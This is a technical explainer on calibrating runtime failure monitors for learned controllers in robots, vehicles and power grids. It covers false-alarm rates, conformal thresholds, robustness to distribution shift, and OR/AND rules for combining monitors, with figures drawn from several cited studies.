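A network that sets generator output every five minutes would have about three false alarms a day and one real failure a year. For half of its alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 settings.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. The monitor is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing one failure outweighs the harm of about 1,050 unnecessary fallbacks. Running a more expensive backup rule for five minutes, three times a day, may be justified if it avoids a blackout. Stopping cars in freeway lanes 1,050 times to prevent one crash would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

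The limit on false alarms can be strict even when failures are common. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. One controller failed in 13.7% of its runs. A monitor that raised the alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when stopping saved little time. To be worth using, it would have had to raise false alarms in fewer than 1.01% of successful runs, but it did so in 7.25%. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would have had to keep false alarms below about 3%. These limits are based only on lost time, and a monitor that prevents damage could be worth using with more false alarms.

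The tests also showed that a high AUROC can be misleading. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that merely counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on AUROC and warning time, but none of 15 comparisons gave clear evidence that acting on their alarms cost less than ignoring them.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a target false-alarm rate into a threshold. For a target of 1%, an engineer could proceed as follows:

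1. Collect 999 normal runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Apply the monitor to each run and record the highest score.
3. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the 990th.
5. In operation, raise the alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. For K runs and a target rate δ, the threshold is the score with rank

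$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

Setting the threshold from the highest score in each run makes the 1% false-alarm rate apply to the whole run, an approach described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). If the 1% applied to each decision instead, 288 independent decisions a day would produce at least one false alarm on 94% of days.

The target also determines how much data the engineer needs. A 5% target requires at least 19 normal runs, a 1% target at least 99, and a target of one false alarm in 100,000 runs at least 99,999. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs for a 5% target, so by this formula the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

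### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{alarm on a new normal run}) \le \delta,$$

provided that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This means that every order of the runs is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new one from the others.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that the probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. An engineer has only one calibration set, so the true false-alarm rate can differ from the target. With 999 calibration runs and a 1% target, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 19 runs and a 5% target, it has about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 10%.

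The 1% target for false alarms is also an average over conditions. If 5% of runs take place in fog, a monitor could raise a false alarm in 20% of the foggy runs and in none of the others, and still meet the target.

This calibration does not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the target. To limit them, an engineer has to calibrate on failures, setting the threshold low enough that nearly all of them would have raised the alarm. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this with sets of 50 unsafe simulated flights and requires an alert 0.25 seconds before the failure. With 50 failures, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 1% takes 99 failures, which the generator network in the earlier example would take about 94 years to produce. In practice the failures have to come from a simulator,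 and the guarantee then covers failures like the simulated ones.

A monitor fitted to data has only an average-case guarantee, the same weakness it was supposed to make up for in the controller. New roadworks or falsified meter readings can invalidate both the controller's test results and the monitor's calibration at the same time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists more ordinary causes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave.

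An alarm threshold set on known tasks can produce far more false alarms on new ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a white-box monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms, but its false-alarm rate on held-out tasks averaged 26.5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes reusing thresholds this way as standard practice, but acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

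Some changes to the input defeat a monitor wherever its threshold is set. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors for a network that reads handwritten digits. One monitor, GradNorm, had an AUROC of 0.89 on images with added noise and 0.00 on images with inverted colours. An AUROC of zero means that every inverted image scored as more normal than every ordinary one, so no threshold could have caught any inverted image without rejecting all the ordinary ones.

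### Calibrating for a stated shift

One reply is to calibrate for conditions that differ from the calibration data by a stated amount. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the shift by total variation distance. This number, ε, is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between calibration and operation. An event with a probability of 0.5% in calibration can therefore have a probability of at most 0.5% + ε in operation. The rank of the threshold becomes

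$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil.$$

With 999 runs and a 1% target, a shift of 0.005 moves the threshold from the 990th score to the 995th. A shift of 0.01 would require a 1,000th score, which does not exist, so the guarantee would hold only if the monitor never raised an alarm.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to temporal-logic rules, whose robustness score ρ is positive when a trajectory satisfies the rule. Their monitor forecasts the rest of the trajectory, computes the score of the forecast and subtracts a margin C. Calibration on earlier forecast errors chooses C so that

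$$P\bigl(\rho_{\text{true}} \ge \rho_{\text{forecast}} - C\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An alarm whenever the right-hand score is zero or less then limits the share of runs that contain a violation without an alarm.

In one example, a simulated F-16 had to stay at or above 60 feet for 105 time steps, and the monitor forecast the last five. Zhao and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 2,000 runs, then increased the random variation in altitude from a standard deviation of 3 feet to 3.5. The bound was supposed to hold in 80% of runs. In 50 repetitions, only the version that allowed for the increased variation met that target.

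In their drone example, lowering the drones' reference speed only slightly, from 6 to 5.9, produced an estimated shift of 0.172. With 500 calibration runs and an 80% target, allowing for that shift raises the margin from the 401st lowest forecast error to the 487th. At that shift, no amount of data could support a guarantee above about 83%.

An 80% promise is also nearly useless when failures are rare. It allows up to 20% of runs to contain a violation without an alarm, so a controller that fails in one run in 100,000 would meet it without a monitor. A useful promise would need a much smaller δ, and therefore an even smaller shift.

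This also requires knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from simulated runs under the new conditions, but note that it is often unknown in practice. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to calibration runs that resemble operation, which requires some data from operation. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes calibrating on deliberately altered runs. This improved a white-box monitor in tests but does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift.

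*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after a wrong forecast and narrows it after correct ones. Over a long period, the error rate approaches the target, even on unfamiliar data. This suits a grid controller that makes hundreds of decisions a day and can soon check each forecast against the outcome. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't rule out an early error that causes a blackout.

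### A learned warning and a fixed final check

Another response is to use the learned monitor only for early warning and leave the final decision to a fixed rule based on physics. The warning should trigger a minor, reversible action, such as slowing a car or bringing a spare generator online, so that a false alarm does little harm. If the danger keeps growing, the fixed rule switches control to the fallback. Missing a failure with the learned monitor leaves less time to prepare, but the fixed rule still works.

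In *ProbGuard* (2025), a learned monitor tested in the Apollo driving simulator predicted traffic-rule violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and collisions up to 38.66 seconds ahead. A car at 30 miles per hour can brake to a stop in about two seconds, so even a quarter of either warning would let it slow gently. The monitor learned from far fewer runs than a formal statistical guarantee would require, but that matters less if a proven check backs it up.

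The final check can be held to a strict limit on missed failures because it uses a model of the system. The monitor in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) encloses all the states the system could be in, given uncertain measurements. It missed no violation in about 700,000 monitored events. Loose enclosures cause false alarms, so most of the work went into tightening them.

Few studies have tested the whole combination. The nearest example, *SECUREVENT* (2026), is about computer security and uses synthetic data. The false-alarm rate was 0.00% for fixed rules, 1.21% for a learned detector and 0.00% for the combination, which also caught much of what the rules had missed. The combination must have filtered the learned detector's alarms, because raising every alarm from either source would have given a false-alarm rate of at least 1.21%. The figures for a car or a power grid are likely to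 differ.

### Combining two alarms

An operator with a black-box and a white-box monitor can act when either raises an alarm (an OR rule) or only when both do (an AND rule). If the monitors have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ and miss rates m₁ and m₂, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{OR:}\quad & f \le f_1+f_2, & m &\le \min(m_1,m_2),\\
\text{AND:}\quad & f \le \min(f_1,f_2), & m &\le m_1+m_2.
\end{aligned}$$

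To keep false alarms at 1% under an OR rule, the engineer can calibrate each monitor to 0.5%.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, counted how often two robot monitors agreed across 75 failed and 75 successful runs. One monitor checks the current camera image for signs of failure, and the other predicts where the planned movement will lead. Neither reads the controller's internal state, but the counts show how the rules work.

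| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Image monitor alone | 45 | 14 |
| Movement monitor alone | 58 | 13 |
| Either (OR) | 62 | 21 |
| Both (AND) | 41 | 6 |

The OR rule caught 21 more failures than the AND rule and raised 15 more false alarms. That is a good tradeoff when half of all runs fail. If one run in 100,000 failed, neither rule would be usable, because the same rates would give about 34,000 false alarms per true alarm under the OR rule and 15,000 under the AND rule.

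The image monitor missed 30 failures and the movement monitor missed 17. If these misses had been independent, both monitors would have missed the same failure about seven times, but this happened 13 times. Liu and colleagues trained both monitors on the same runs, and the two share the component that turns features into a risk score. The shared runs or the shared component could explain the overlap, as could failures that are hard to detect.

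Monitors trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases, as separately written programs do. A kind of failure missing from the data is likely to be unfamiliar to two such monitors, even if one reads activations and the other reads camera images.

In Advani's test on LaneSegNet, the lane-drawing network, combining the black-box and white-box monitors' scores helped only slightly. When the black-box monitor alone rejected the riskiest fifth of the images, 32.86% of the remaining ones were still failures. Using the combined score lowered this to 32.78%.

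A second monitor is more likely to help if it has its own sensor and relies on physics instead of the same training runs. If this physical check alone guarantees safety whenever it raises no alarm, adding a learned monitor with an OR rule, where either monitor can trigger the alarm, preserves the worst-case guarantee but causes more false alarms. An AND rule, where both must agree, loses the guarantee because the learned monitor can miss a failure that the physical check detected.
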